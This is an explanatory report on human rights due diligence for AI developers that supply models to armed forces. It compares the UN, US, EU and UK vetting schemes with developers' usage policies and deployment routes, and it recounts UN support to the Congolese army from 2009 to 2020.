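# Human Rights Due Diligence When AI Developers Supply Models to Armed Forces

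## What due diligence on an armed force is, and how AI models reach armed forces

Armies, police forces and intelligence agencies get much of what they use from outside suppliers, including training, money, vehicles, weapons, software and, in the last few years, large AI models. A supplier that wants to avoid contributing to torture or unlawful killing must decide what it needs to find out about a security force before helping it, and what it must do if that force commits abuses.

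Human rights due diligence means checking systematically, before and during a relationship, whether one's support or product is linked to serious abuses, and acting on the findings. Acting is usually harder than checking, since it may mean losing a customer or an ally.

The United Nations and the United States have both run such checks on armed forces for well over a decade. The UN's Human Rights Due Diligence Policy (HRDDP) binds every UN body that supports non-UN security forces. The Leahy laws, two US statutes, bar assistance to a foreign unit when credible information implicates it in a gross violation of human rights. AI developers have no checks as old or as detailed. How much of the UN and US approaches they could adopt depends partly on how they deliver their models.

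The recipient is the military, police or intelligence body that gets the support. A unit is a part of that body with its own commander, such as a battalion or a police squad. The distinction matters because an army with a decent overall record may still contain a brigade that murders prisoners. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, which governs targeting, detention and the protection of civilians. It normally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter in battle, but shooting a prisoner is a war crime. Human rights law still applies during armed conflict, as the campaign group Privacy International argued in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). The group wants companies that supply military AI to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

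Leverage is a supplier's ability to change what a recipient does by giving support, attaching conditions to it or withholding it. A supplier has less leverage when the recipient can get that support elsewhere. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the AI developer Anthropic that the Department of Defense (the Department of War since 2025) had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Leverage is weaker still when the customer is the supplier's own government, because the government also holds public power over the supplier. The court held that the government later retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic.

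### Who, what for, and does it work

Due diligence on an AI sale can examine who the recipient is, what the recipient will use the model for, and whether the model works safely in that use. A sale can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. Testing a model for accuracy would not stop a police unit with a history of torture from using it to find dissidents faster. A disciplined air force could pass vetting and still hit a clinic because the model misread an image.

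The UN policy and the Leahy laws focus mainly on the recipient, whereas AI developers' usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up, focus mainly on how the product is used. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), for example, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include national security and law enforcement as well as housing, education and insurance. The rule applies equally to a letting agent and an intelligence agency, regardless of their past conduct.

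Checking use is harder for a general-purpose model than for a rifle or a truck, because the model can do very different kinds of work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave examples of military work with the company's Llama models in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024). Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was adapting it to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. A supplier that approves the maintenance work has learned very little about the planning work, and one customer may want both.

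Checking whether a model works reliably and safely requires information from both the developer and the military, because the military doesn't know how the model was trained and the developer often doesn't know how the military uses it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) warned that AI errors can lead a force to misidentify civilians as targets even with humans in the loop, because operators may defer too readily to the system's recommendations. They also doubted whether the Pentagon has the data to check such systems properly, since so many are proprietary.

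Developers sometimes limit how a model may be used because they doubt its reliability. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic explained its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans partly by saying that it had never tested its model, Claude, for either. A developer could in principle lift such a ban once the model improves, but a better model would not be a reason to lift a ban on helping a unit that tortures.

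In July 2026, OpenAI published a set of principles for national security partnerships alongside *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles are the fullest attempt by a developer to cover all three checks. For partners outside the obvious democratic allies, OpenAI promises to weigh democratic governance, respect for human rights, meaningful oversight and the risks of the particular deployment, and not to treat strategic alignment as decisive by itself. It refuses to support uses that facilitate war crimes or other gross violations of human rights, and it requires that a model be reliable enough for its purpose. It does not rule out targeting, but it promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of it. These principles are closer to the UN and US schemes than any ordinary usage policy is, but their criteria apply to governments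 and legal systems and include no test for a battalion or its commander. OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment", a much looser standard than credible information about one unit.

### From barring military work to seeking it

Developers need such criteria because they no longer refuse armed forces as a class. OpenAI's policies banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted the words (The Intercept, 2024). In its changelog for that date, OpenAI said only that it wanted to be clearer and give more guidance for each service. By October, OpenAI (2024) described a formal review of each proposed national security use, while still forbidding anyone to harm people or develop weapons with its technology. In November 2024 Clegg announced that Meta was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors,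 including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. He expressed a wish to support America's "closest allies too", but named no allied military as a user. Google followed in February 2025. Its 2018 principles had ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, along with surveillance that breaks international norms. In its *Responsible AI* post, Google replaced these commitments with a promise to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company post that did not mention the old promises, Fortune (2025) reported. The companies' own pages confirm their new positions, but none mentions that an old restriction was removed.

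### How a model reaches a military user

A developer's power over a model after a sale depends on who runs the model, whatever the developer checked beforehand. A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and software that feeds prompts to it and returns its outputs. Whoever controls the computers that hold the weights can generally read and filter prompts and turn the service off.

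Developers can limit what a model does in three ways, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy. The effects of training are built into the weights, so every customer receives them. The safeguards help only where someone runs them and passes on the results. Customers promise to follow the policy, but the developer can enforce it only against breaches it learns of.

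| Route | What the developer can see | What it can restrict | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own interface | Prompts, outputs and the account, subject to privacy terms | Training, live safeguards, usage policy | The account |
| A cloud provider | Often nothing; some models require data sharing | Training and policy; the cloud company does most of the monitoring | Little directly; the cloud company controls access |
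| A contractor's product | Mostly what the contractor passes on | Training and its terms with the contractor | Supply to the contractor, if the contract allows |
| A classified network | Nothing, or what cleared staff and tools can observe | Training and contract; live safeguards in some deals | Nothing, or a cloud service it still helps to run |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing | Training, which users can alter, and a licence | Nothing |

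A developer has the most control when customers use its model through its own website or connect their software to the model through the developer's interface. OpenAI's *Usage policies* state that violations can lead to suspension or termination of an account. Even then, the developer may not know who is using an account, because a military officer who signs up with a private email address looks like any other user.

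Cloud companies host other developers' models in their own data centres, which puts a second firm between developer and user. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, said in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that its Bedrock service did not share customers' data with developers, who could not enter the accounts that hosted their models. This changed for some models in 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must agree to data sharing before they can use those models, while others still have a zero-retention setting. Analysts at Securosis accused Amazon of breaking its deal with customers, many of whom had chosen Bedrock because developers could not see their data. Their complaint is reasonable, but the privacy that a bank buys from a cloud company makes due diligence harder, because it also prevents a developer from noticing that a military customer has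 broken the developer's rules.

The cloud company does some of its own monitoring for misuse. Amazon may use automated tools to detect breaches of its own terms and of developers' policies, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft can suspend or end a customer's access after confirmed abuse, though customers with highly sensitive data may apply to switch off human review of their prompts. When Microsoft stores prompts from its OpenAI service, it keeps them for up to 30 days and OpenAI cannot read them, according to a Microsoft employee (Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). In Azure Government, the version for US public bodies, Microsoft leaves some abuse monitoring off and makes the customer responsible for detecting its own misuse, although automated content filters stay on by default.

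Contractors add another layer between the developer and the armed force. An announcement on Business Wire described Claude models inside Palantir's AI platform, running on Amazon's cloud, for US defence and intelligence organisations. Three companies are therefore involved before the model reaches a soldier or analyst. The contractor may also build something very different from the original product. Toh and Ayoub mention a drone-swarm project in which the software company Applied Intuition planned to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. A developer in this position may know the contractor well but not know which unit uses the result. Officials who administer US military aid call a similar problem non-traceable assistance, meaning aid whose final recipient unit is unknown when they hand it over.

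A developer may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network, or to control it. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not view prompts, alter the model or shut it down on Department of Defense systems. A limited safeguard assigned risk scores to prompts, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Cloud providers and the department tested each new model before approving it for operations, while Anthropic only responded to feedback and requests. These findings deserve more weight than most company statements about deployment because the government initially alleged that Anthropic kept backdoor access, then produced no evidence of it.

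The developer still has some leverage. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace it. As long as models improve quickly, a military that wants the next one has to come back to the developer, which can then ask questions or refuse. This gives the developer a say over future supply every few months, but it does not stop an abuse already under way.

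OpenAI has described a classified arrangement in which it keeps more control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run and update its own safety classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), keep security-cleared staff involved and stay off "edge devices", the hardware that forces carry into the field. It also said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI published this the day after reaching the deal, so it is evidence of how the arrangement was designed, not of how it performs. In its July principles, OpenAI concedes that its own visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited". Still, the contrast with Anthropic's position suggests that how little a developer can see on classified systems depends partly on what the parties agree to build.

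Developers have the least control over models whose weights can be downloaded. Once Meta publishes a Llama model, anyone who gets hold of it "can essentially do whatever they want", as Gizmodo put it. The licence terms still apply, but Meta has no connection to the running model that would let it detect a breach. AWS similarly says that a standalone copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, processes data locally, independently of DeepSeek's own data collection. Users can also change the behaviour a developer trained into a model by retraining the weights, as Scale AI did with Llama. Clegg noted that IBM was bringing Llama to national security agencies in data centres the agencies manage themselves. Meta could choose its American partners for that work, but the published weights were also available to forces it had never assessed, and it could not recall the weights after publishing them.

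## How the UN decides whether to support a security force

UN bodies train police officers, pay soldiers' allowances, provide armies with trucks and fuel, and sometimes run joint operations with troops they do not command. Since 2011 they have had to assess those forces before supporting them. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, introduced the Human Rights Due Diligence Policy (HRDDP) after UN peacekeepers had supported Congolese army operations in which soldiers killed and raped civilians. He later sent the text to the General Assembly and the Security Council and stressed that it rested on obligations states had already accepted (Ban, 2013, *Identical letters dated 25 February 2013 from the Secretary-General*).

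A UN body may not support a security force when there are "substantial grounds for believing there is a real risk" that the force will commit grave violations, and when the authorities fail to reduce that risk. If a force that already receives support is committing grave violations, the UN body must press the authorities to end them. If the violations continue, it must suspend support.

The United Nations (2015) later issued a guidance note with templates, sample conditions and a sample letter to governments. The policy is mandatory, but most of the note is advice. Several of the most useful procedures appear only in the note, so a UN body can skip them without breaking the policy.

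### What counts as support

Support covers training, mentoring and technical help meant to improve a force's operational capabilities, as well as help to the ministries and headquarters that run the force. It also covers money, logistics for field operations, planning, fire support and joint operations. Money counts "whatever the source of the funds", so a UN agency that only passes a donor's money to a police force must still assess that force. Help delivered through a partner organisation counts too. The recipient can be an army, a paramilitary or police force, an intelligence service, a border guard, the civilian authority directly in charge of any of these, or a regional organisation's peacekeeping force.

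The policy exempts training in humanitarian, human rights and refugee law, so the UN can still teach these laws to forces that violate them. It also exempts advice on legislation and codes of conduct, help tied directly to human rights compliance, talks to secure humanitarian access, relief operations, mediation and medical evacuation.

The UN's note advises staff to read these exemptions narrowly, partly because a force that receives only exempt help might otherwise conclude that abuse is acceptable. The note also recommends using common sense to decide who belongs to a security force. For example, it includes prison officers because of the work they do, although the policy does not list them. The policy does not cover private security companies, non-state armed groups or the UN's own peacekeepers.

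Staff have still struggled with these boundaries. For *Applying the UN Human Rights Due Diligence Policy in Peacebuilding* (2024), Bapt, McGowan and colleagues interviewed people who ran projects for the UN's Peacebuilding Fund. Some seemed to assume that medical or humanitarian supplies were always exempt. Others doubted that prison staff counted as security forces, although the 2015 note had already settled that point.

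### What counts as a grave violation

Under paragraph 12, a unit commits grave violations if it commits war crimes, crimes against humanity, gross violations of human rights (such as summary executions, torture, enforced disappearances, enslavement and rape) or refoulement, the forced return of refugees to a place where they face persecution. The acts must occur on a significant scale or with significant frequency, and so be "more than isolated or merely sporadic phenomena". The sentence is badly constructed, so it is unclear whether this condition applies to the whole list or only to the later items. If it applies to the whole list, a single murder of a prisoner would not disqualify a battalion. A unit also meets the definition if a significant number of its members repeatedly violate humanitarian, human rights or refugee law, even in less serious ways.

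The rule on commanders is stricter. A unit counts as committing grave violations if there are substantial grounds to suspect one of its senior commanders of a war crime or a gross violation. This covers both direct participation and command responsibility, which is a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have prevented or punished. The same applies if a senior commander failed to prevent or investigate other violations that their troops committed on a significant scale.

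A battalion with a clean record can therefore become ineligible on the day a colonel suspected of torture takes command, and eligible again when the army moves the colonel elsewhere. This gives governments an easy way to comply. The transfer removes the colonel from one command, but under the definition, the army can still post the colonel to a unit that the UN does not support.

A ministry or headquarters meets the definition only if it fails to take effective measures to investigate and prosecute those responsible for grave violations by a unit under its command. A defence ministry that prosecutes members of a unit for torture can therefore keep receiving UN support even while the UN denies support to that unit.

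### Assessing the recipient

Suppose an army asks a UN mission for trucks and fuel to move two battalions into a district held by rebels. Under paragraph 14 of the policy, the mission must assess the risks and benefits before it agrees. It looks at each battalion's record, whether the army has held offenders to account, and whether the army has taken adequate steps to prevent further abuses. The mission must also consider how giving or refusing the support would affect its influence over the battalions' conduct, and whether it could monitor how they use the support and what effect it has. It then uses these factors and the wider context to judge the risk that the battalions will commit grave violations anyway.

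The UN's influence over a force can be a reason to support it or not. According to the United Nations, a force that depends on UN help has more reason to listen than one that gets only a small part of its supplies from the UN. Refusing help can also endanger civilians, because soldiers without food or water may loot. But the help may be what allows a force to launch an operation that endangers civilians.

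Under the guidance note, assessors should also look for laws or orders that make abuse more likely, such as a shoot-to-kill policy. They should consider the type of operation, since fighting in a crowded town endangers civilians whatever the unit's record, and whether the particular support could help the unit commit abuses. The template for written assessments includes a heading for political and reputational risk.

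Assessors do not have to prove that past crimes took place. They review reliable reports from UN human rights staff, courts, campaign groups, journalists and the force itself, and they include lesser violations because these can lead to worse ones. The policy requires "substantial grounds" for believing there is a future risk, but it sets no standard of proof for past incidents. The note once misquotes "substantial grounds" as "reasonable grounds", which sounds easier to meet, but the policy's wording is binding.

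The assessor then rates the risk as low, medium or high. A low rating means grave violations are unlikely and the authorities would probably deal with them promptly, so support can begin. A medium rating means mitigating measures could reduce the risk enough for support to go ahead, and the UN expects this rating to be common where it works. A high rating means grave violations are a real likelihood and would go unaddressed. The UN body must then withhold support, though it may be able to redesign the project or leave out the dangerous units. The assessor has no formula for choosing a rating, and two honest officials could easily rate the same battalion differently.

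To make assessments more consistent, the note recommends, but does not require, a shared baseline for each country, called a General and Preliminary Risk Assessment Framework (GPRAF). The UN bodies in the country, led by the most senior UN official there, map the security forces, their chains of command, their senior officers and the support each force receives. They also collect the available reports of abuse. A body considering a particular request must still make its own assessment, but it can start from the shared one. This helps most in missions that receive frequent requests and have to answer quickly.

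To screen individual recipients, the UN body asks the government, where possible, for a list of the units and people who will receive support, with each person's full name, rank, military ID number, and date and place of birth. The defence ministry or another responsible authority certifies the list. If a unit is too large to list in full, the UN body asks for the names of its commanders. Staff can then run background checks. Asking for these details also lets the army know that the UN could trace its soldiers if they commit abuses.

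Screening individuals can miss abuses, because many reports identify a battalion or a police force without naming anyone. A person may pass only because no witness knew their name. The UN advises assessors to take reports about a whole unit as seriously as reports about a person, and warns that screening alone may not satisfy the policy.

### Future risk, causation and monitoring

The UN test is based on what a force is likely to do next. A terrible record does not automatically bar a unit, since the army may have jailed the offenders and replaced the commander. A new unit with no record can still fail because of its orders or mission. This flexibility also makes the test easier to apply too leniently. A forecast is harder to disprove than a finding about the past, so an official who wants a project to go ahead can choose to believe that the latest training has worked.

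The UN can refuse support if the recipient may commit grave violations in the context of the support or during the same period, without having to show that its own help would cause them. If one of the battalions tortured detainees in its barracks without using any UN fuel, the UN would still have to act. The UN considers whether its help could contribute to abuse, but does not have to establish this before refusing. If it did, it would often fail, because a particular killing is hard to trace to a tank of fuel or a week of training.

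A UN body has a duty to monitor even when monitoring is difficult. If a risk exists and monitoring is impossible in practice, the body "may have to reconsider its support altogether", in the words of the United Nations. This wording is weaker than a ban and appears in the note, not in the policy, but it makes a supplier's ignorance a reason for caution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that cannot see how a risky customer uses its model on a classified network would have to ask whether to supply the model at all.

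### From written notice to suspension

Before support begins, the senior UN official in the country should write to the authorities to explain the policy, including that the UN cannot support a unit whose commander faces substantiated allegations of grave violations. An army that knows this in advance may choose different units or officers. When the UN supported African Union forces, it wrote to the African Union and the countries contributing troops, and asked for information about the commanding officers.

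If the assessment shows a risk that the UN can reduce, the UN body identifies mitigating measures, preferably in a written agreement with the recipient. The army may have to carry out some of them before support starts and others while it continues. In the example of the two battalions, the mission could:

- exclude one battalion or particular officers;
- require the army to start proceedings over an earlier killing;
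- train the officers in the law of armed conflict;
- take part in planning, so that it can change a plan that endangers civilians;
- have the army suspend a dangerous rule of engagement;
- require a weekly report of every incident that may have involved civilians.

The note recommends the word "incident" because an army might otherwise leave out events that it did not regard as violations. It also advises combining training with measures on accountability or reporting, rather than relying on training alone. This is sensible because a soldier who has been taught that torture is prohibited can still expect to go unpunished for it.

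Once support begins, designated staff monitor the recipient's conduct, record allegations and check that the support is used as intended. They must raise allegations with the recipient and follow them up, but they do not have to establish that a violation took place. In peacekeeping missions, human rights staff usually do most of this work. Where the UN has neither a mission nor a human rights office, the body providing support must set up its own monitoring.

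When reliable information gives the UN substantial grounds for believing that a recipient is committing grave violations, it intercedes. Typically, a designated staff member in the UN field office first raises the allegations with a counterpart in the force, suggests corrective action and asks what the force has done. If the force does not reply and act within a set time, a more senior official approaches a more senior officer. The matter can pass through three levels before the head of the UN body's country office takes it to the government. The policy sets no deadlines, so each office chooses its own. If these are long, a unit could continue its abuses for months while the complaint moves up the ranks.

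If grave violations continue after intercession, paragraph 27 requires the UN body to suspend or withdraw support. The policy's core principles require suspension only for "the offending elements", so the mission could stop supplying one battalion and continue supplying the other. The mission must also have a procedure for assessing the dangers of a suspension, including danger to UN personnel. Monitoring continues after a suspension so that the UN can decide whether to resume support.

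### Where the policy is weak

The UN body that wants to provide support is also responsible for assessing the recipient. Peacekeeping missions have some separation between these roles, because human rights staff usually carry out the assessment, and some missions have a task force that reviews requests and advises the leadership. An agency working alone may have no separation, and its staff may need to deliver a project and stay on good terms with a government. The *Human Rights Due Diligence Policy on UN support to non-UN security forces* requires senior managers at headquarters to review its implementation regularly, but it gives no outside body the power to overturn a rating.

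The policy does not require dedicated staff or a separate budget. Each UN body must have a framework for applying the policy, and the framework should cover resources "as required". The guidance note lets each body decide whether its existing staff can do the work.

UN bodies have applied the policy unevenly. Bapt and colleagues examined 92 peacebuilding projects and found 28 that involved security forces. Twelve of those seemed to provide only legal training, which is exempt from the policy. The policy probably covered the other 16, but only four had clearly applied it. The true number may be higher, since some UN bodies may have considered the policy without recording it. Poor records are still a failure, because the 2015 note calls for a written assessment, and without one nobody can check what risks the staff considered. The UN Development Programme had a worldwide system for identifying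 projects that needed an assessment, while UN Women had no formal internal procedure.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a rating was reasonable. UN bodies usually do not show the assessment even to the government concerned, and share only their concerns and the measures they want. Some secrecy makes sense, because an assessment could expose a witness. Paragraph 24 calls for official UN reports to cover the support, the safeguards and their effects, but UN bodies can satisfy it without publishing their reasoning about a particular unit. The UN's internal auditors (OIOS) examined how the policy worked in Somalia, but their *Audit of the implementation of the United Nations human rights due diligence* (2023) is confidential. According to its public entry, the audit made eight important recommendations, and none is marked as implemented.

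The Security Council may instruct a peacekeeping mission to help a national army that then fails the test. Under paragraph 28, if cutting off support would have a critical impact on the mission's ability to do its job, the Secretary-General should inform the Council and seek its advice. UN agencies with the same problem go to their own governing bodies.

The paragraph does not give the Council a power to waive the cut-off, and under the text, suspension may be necessary where continued support would implicate the UN in grave violations. But the Secretary-General issued the policy and cannot bind the Council. In the 2013 letter, Ban could only "trust" that the Council and the Assembly would take it into account. A referral therefore puts a human rights decision before governments, some of which may be allies of the army in question.

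### The EU and UK versions

EU foreign ministers approved a similar policy on 19 February 2024, according to *EU adopts due diligence policy to anchor human rights systematically*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The policy, *European Union's human rights and international humanitarian law due diligence policy* (EEAS, 2023), covers EU missions abroad and the European Peace Facility, which funds military aid, including weapons. It also uses low, medium and high ratings.

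The EU's definitions are broader than the UN's in some ways. Recipients can include courts, private military companies and guerrilla forces. The list of serious human rights violations includes unlawful imprisonment, and violations on the list need not be frequent or widespread. When the EU supplies equipment, monitoring should include field visits and spot checks.

The EU's rule on ending support is less strict than the UN's. If serious violations occur and the recipient does nothing about them, EU support "may have to be suspended or terminated", whereas the UN must suspend support if grave violations continue after it has interceded. EU member states are only encouraged to align their own practices with the EU's.

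There is little public evidence yet of how well the EU policy works. The EU issued a handbook for staff in June 2025 and planned a three-day course for about 20 people in June 2026, according to CEP's *EU Human Rights and Due Diligence Policy (HRDDP) Training* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service was preparing an assessment, due in April 2026, of problems in applying the policy.

The UK FCDO's *Overseas Security and Justice Assistance (OSJA) Human Rights Guidance*, first published in December 2011 and last updated in January 2017, depends much more on causation than the UN policy does. It requires officials to judge whether British help carries a serious risk of contributing, "directly or significantly", to a breach of human rights or humanitarian law. A unit with a bad record could pass if the help had no significant connection to its abuses, although officials would also have to consider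 the risk to Britain's reputation. The guidance also covers some harms that the UN policy does not name, including the death penalty and unfair trials.

British officials normally refer cases with a high rating to ministers, who can still approve assistance. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the Foreign Office's general policy is not to publish assessments, so that officials can be candid. The public therefore seldom sees the reasoning. In December 2024, a coalition of campaign groups warned that a government review of the guidance risked "rubber stamping" a deeply flawed policy (Reprieve, 2024). The following March, the Foreign Office minister West (2025, *Human Rights*) told Parliament that the review was still under way.

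The British guidance is also the most specific about software. For projects that handle data on identifiable people, such as biometric records or intelligence, the UK government suggests writing terms of use into the software licence and restricting some functions until users have completed accredited human rights training. It also suggests audit logs and a built-in way to lock the software down. An AI developer could adopt all of these measures for a model it runs itself.

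## How the UN policy worked in Congo and later missions

The HRDDP came out of an operation that UN officials had feared would go badly. In 2009 the Congolese army launched Kimia II, an offensive in eastern Congo against the FDLR, a Rwandan militia that included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. The UN peacekeeping mission, MONUC (MONUSCO from 2010), helped plan the operation, carried soldiers to battle zones and supplied them with food and ammunition.

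That April, the UN's lawyers had warned the peacekeeping department about this kind of help, according to internal documents reported in Gettleman (2009), *UN Warned not to Join Congo Peace Keeping Operation*. They advised that peacekeepers could not join operations with the army if there were substantial grounds for believing there was a real risk of soldiers violating the law of armed conflict. The HRDDP's test for refusing support later used almost the same words. If violations became widespread or serious, the lawyers wrote, the mission had to leave the operation altogether. They also warned against any manoeuvre led by Jean Bosco Ntaganda, a former rebel whom the International Criminal Court wanted for war crimes.

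The mission went ahead. Human Rights Watch later documented that Congolese soldiers had deliberately killed at least 270 civilians. That December, a journalist put a figure of 1,400 deaths to Ban Ki-moon, but that figure also covered killings by rebels and Rwandan troops, according to UN News' *UN has suspended cooperation with army units accused of rights abuses* (2009). The Congolese government had assured the mission that Ntaganda was not involved, but UN investigators then found documents showing that he was the operation's deputy commander.

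On 1 November 2009 Alain Le Roy, the head of UN peacekeeping, announced that the UN mission in Congo would stop supporting the Congolese army's 213th Brigade. Human Rights Watch (2009) reported that the mission's investigators had found that soldiers had killed at least 62 civilians. The killings took place between May and September, so the announcement came months after they began. According to the Mail & Guardian, Le Roy did not say how many of the brigade's units would lose support.

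The Security Council decided to continue supporting the rest of Kimia II. Le Roy told Gettleman that the offensive had driven the rebels from their strongholds and that they would return and take revenge on villages if it stopped. By contrast, Crisis Group's *UN Must Stop Backing Congo's Disastrous Operation Against Marauding Rebel Militias* (2009) said that the army had made no real progress and that its attacks had already prompted massive reprisals. Both accounts accept that civilians would suffer whichever option the UN chose, but they disagree about which would lead to more deaths.

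Continuing to support the Congolese army also damaged the UN's reputation for neutrality. Some international charities refused UN armed escorts, and the Red Cross began inspecting UN camps for former fighters as if they were prisons, according to Congo Research Group's *A leaked report calls into question UN support to the Congolese army* (2016).

### From one brigade to a UN-wide policy

The mission had drafted conditions for its support in September 2009, well after Kimia II began. In December the Security Council put conditions into the mission's mandate. Support became "strictly conditioned" on the army's compliance with humanitarian, human rights and refugee law and on effective joint planning (quoted in Congo Research Group, 2010). If the mission suspected a unit of grave violations, it had to raise the matter with the army's command and withdraw support if the situation persisted.

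This "conditionality policy" was cruder than the HRDDP that grew out of it. The mission looked mainly at a unit's human rights record, then approved or refused support. It could not yet approve support subject to mitigating measures, according to *Enabling Support by Mitigating Risk* (Levine-Spound 2020), a study for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group. A unit with a bad record had little to gain by improving, since the mission could not offer it support in return for specific changes.

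### The two generals

In January 2015 the FDLR let a deadline for voluntary disarmament pass, and Congo and the UN prepared a joint offensive. The UN mission helped plan it and moved its own troops into position. On 25 January the Congolese army gave command of the operations in North Kivu to two generals whom the UN suspected of human rights abuses. They were Bruno Mandevu, who was to lead the fight against the FDLR, and Fall Sikabwe, the army's commander in the province.

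The UN demanded that Congo replace the commanders. Congo refused, and its government spokesman, Lambert Mende, said it would replace a senior commander only after a court conviction, according to DW's *UN support for DRC army stopped* (2015). The HRDDP requires only substantial grounds for suspecting a senior commander. Under Congo's standard, a government could keep a suspected commander in place indefinitely by not prosecuting him.

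The United Nations (2015) reported to the Security Council that the mission had told the government on 11 and 13 February that it could not support the operation. The mission suspended support to the units involved from 13 February. Two days later President Joseph Kabila said the army would fight without the UN, and by the end of the month it had begun to do so.

The cut-off was narrow, and the mission went on working with the police and with the army against other militias, particularly the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF). In the same reporting period, it had screened the records of 124 army and police commanders and deputies whose units had requested support, and found seven of them, and the units under them, ineligible. Twelve requests were for joint military operations and 26 for other help such as transport, fuel, rations and training. The mission refused about 6 per cent of commanders,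 which is low for an army with this reputation. This could be because the army had learned which officers to leave off its requests or because the mission was lenient, but the figures are not enough to tell which.

The UN also weakened its case against the generals by publishing no details of the allegations. Several senior Congolese officers said they were puzzled to find Mandevu on its list. Vogel's *After UN-Kinshasa fallout, operations against FDLR begin in eastern DRC* pointed out that the mission had recently worked with Sikabwe in another province under a waiver. The waiver made it easier for the government to present the refusal as arbitrary. The UN may have had reasons for secrecy, but Congolese officers could not learn from the decision without knowing its grounds.

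The generals may not have been the only reason for the split, for which the news agency IRIN described at least three competing theories. It reported that on 29 January the army's chief of staff presented a new plan that left out the UN's combat brigade and gave the mission only a logistical role. If the army already wanted the UN less involved, the threat to withdraw was weaker than it looked.

### A year of fighting apart

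The loss of UN help hurt Congo's offensive, though how much is disputed. The government said it had decimated the FDLR. UN officials and independent analysts said that poor logistics had hampered the army and that it had failed to kill or capture the most important rebel leaders, according to a Reuters report that VOA carried in January 2016. UN officials had an interest in believing that the army needed them, but the independent analysts had no obvious interest in believing so.

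The UN lost its role in the operation, so it could no longer shape the army's plans against the FDLR or attach conditions to its own supplies. It soon said it would accept safeguards other than the generals' removal, but talks still stalled for months.

Civilians suffered badly while the army fought without UN support. In North Kivu, attacks and revenge killings involving the FDLR and local militias displaced about 75,000 people between October 2015 and early 2016, according to the United Nations (2016). On 7 January, suspected FDLR fighters killed 16 civilians in the village of Miriki. The UN reported that new army operations had added to tension between the Hutu and Nande communities. It did not count soldiers' abuses during the offensive separately, so its figures cannot show whether the two generals' troops behaved as badly as the UN had feared. They also cannot show whether civilians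 would have been safer with UN support, which had not prevented reprisals and mass displacement during Kimia II.

Kabila authorised renewed cooperation on 11 January 2016, the two sides signed an arrangement on 28 January, and the army issued orders to carry it out on 23 February. Under the arrangement, the two sides would set up a formal process for handling allegations against commanders, while the mission adopted a new internal system for assessing risk. MONUSCO said it was confident these measures would keep the operations it supported within the HRDDP. A joint offensive against the FDLR began on 24 May, according to The EastAfrican's *Monusco and Kinshasa forces go after FDLR militia* (2016).

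The UN and Congo disagreed about what had happened to the generals. Hervé Ladsous, by then head of UN peacekeeping, said that one faced charges and the other had moved to a different post. Congo's information minister replied that nobody had stood trial and that one general was still in the same job, according to Congo Research Group. One of the two, Sikabwe, became the army's chief of staff in July 2020, according to *DRC* (2020), a news report on that month's military reshuffle. The UN adopted new procedures after the dispute, but there was no clear sign that Congo had held either general to account.

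Congo Research Group also questioned whether the UN should have been so eager to return. Days after the deal, a letter leaked in which UN-appointed investigators concluded that Congolese soldiers might have killed UN peacekeepers, though the mission's own inquiry had blamed the ADF. The group's eyewitness research supported the investigators, which suggests that the mission's wish for good relations may have affected how it judged its partner.

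### Vetting as routine work

By 2020 the mission rarely refused support outright. Levine-Spound found that it usually approved support with mitigating measures attached. Levine-Spound's study is the fullest independent study of the policy in Congo among the evaluations described here. It draws on interviews in 2019 and early 2020 with 286 people, including 77 mission staff, 69 Congolese civilians, 49 civil society leaders and ten Congolese military officials.

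The mission had a 15-post team for this work and a database of army and police units and their commanders. The team drew on human rights reports, press coverage and information from the mission's own soldiers, then made a recommendation to the mission's leaders. A decision generally took less than a week, and routine transport requests often took 48 hours. For longer operations, the mission could clear units in advance for up to three months, so that peacekeepers could help them at once in an emergency. Before renewing a clearance, it reviewed how the units had used the support.

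One UN military official said the mission would never help commanders under UN sanctions, not even by giving them a seat on its aircraft.

Other conditions had changed because the early ones were too burdensome to carry out. The mission's human rights staff worked with its military staff on more practical measures, such as legal training, joint planning and legal advisers in army units. Many commanders had to attend local committees where UN staff, Congolese human rights officials and sometimes residents raised specific allegations. One UN official used these meetings to tell commanders what they had to do for support to continue. Congolese authorities had created the committees in 2007, before the UN had a policy, so the UN was giving officers a reason to use an existing Congolese institution.

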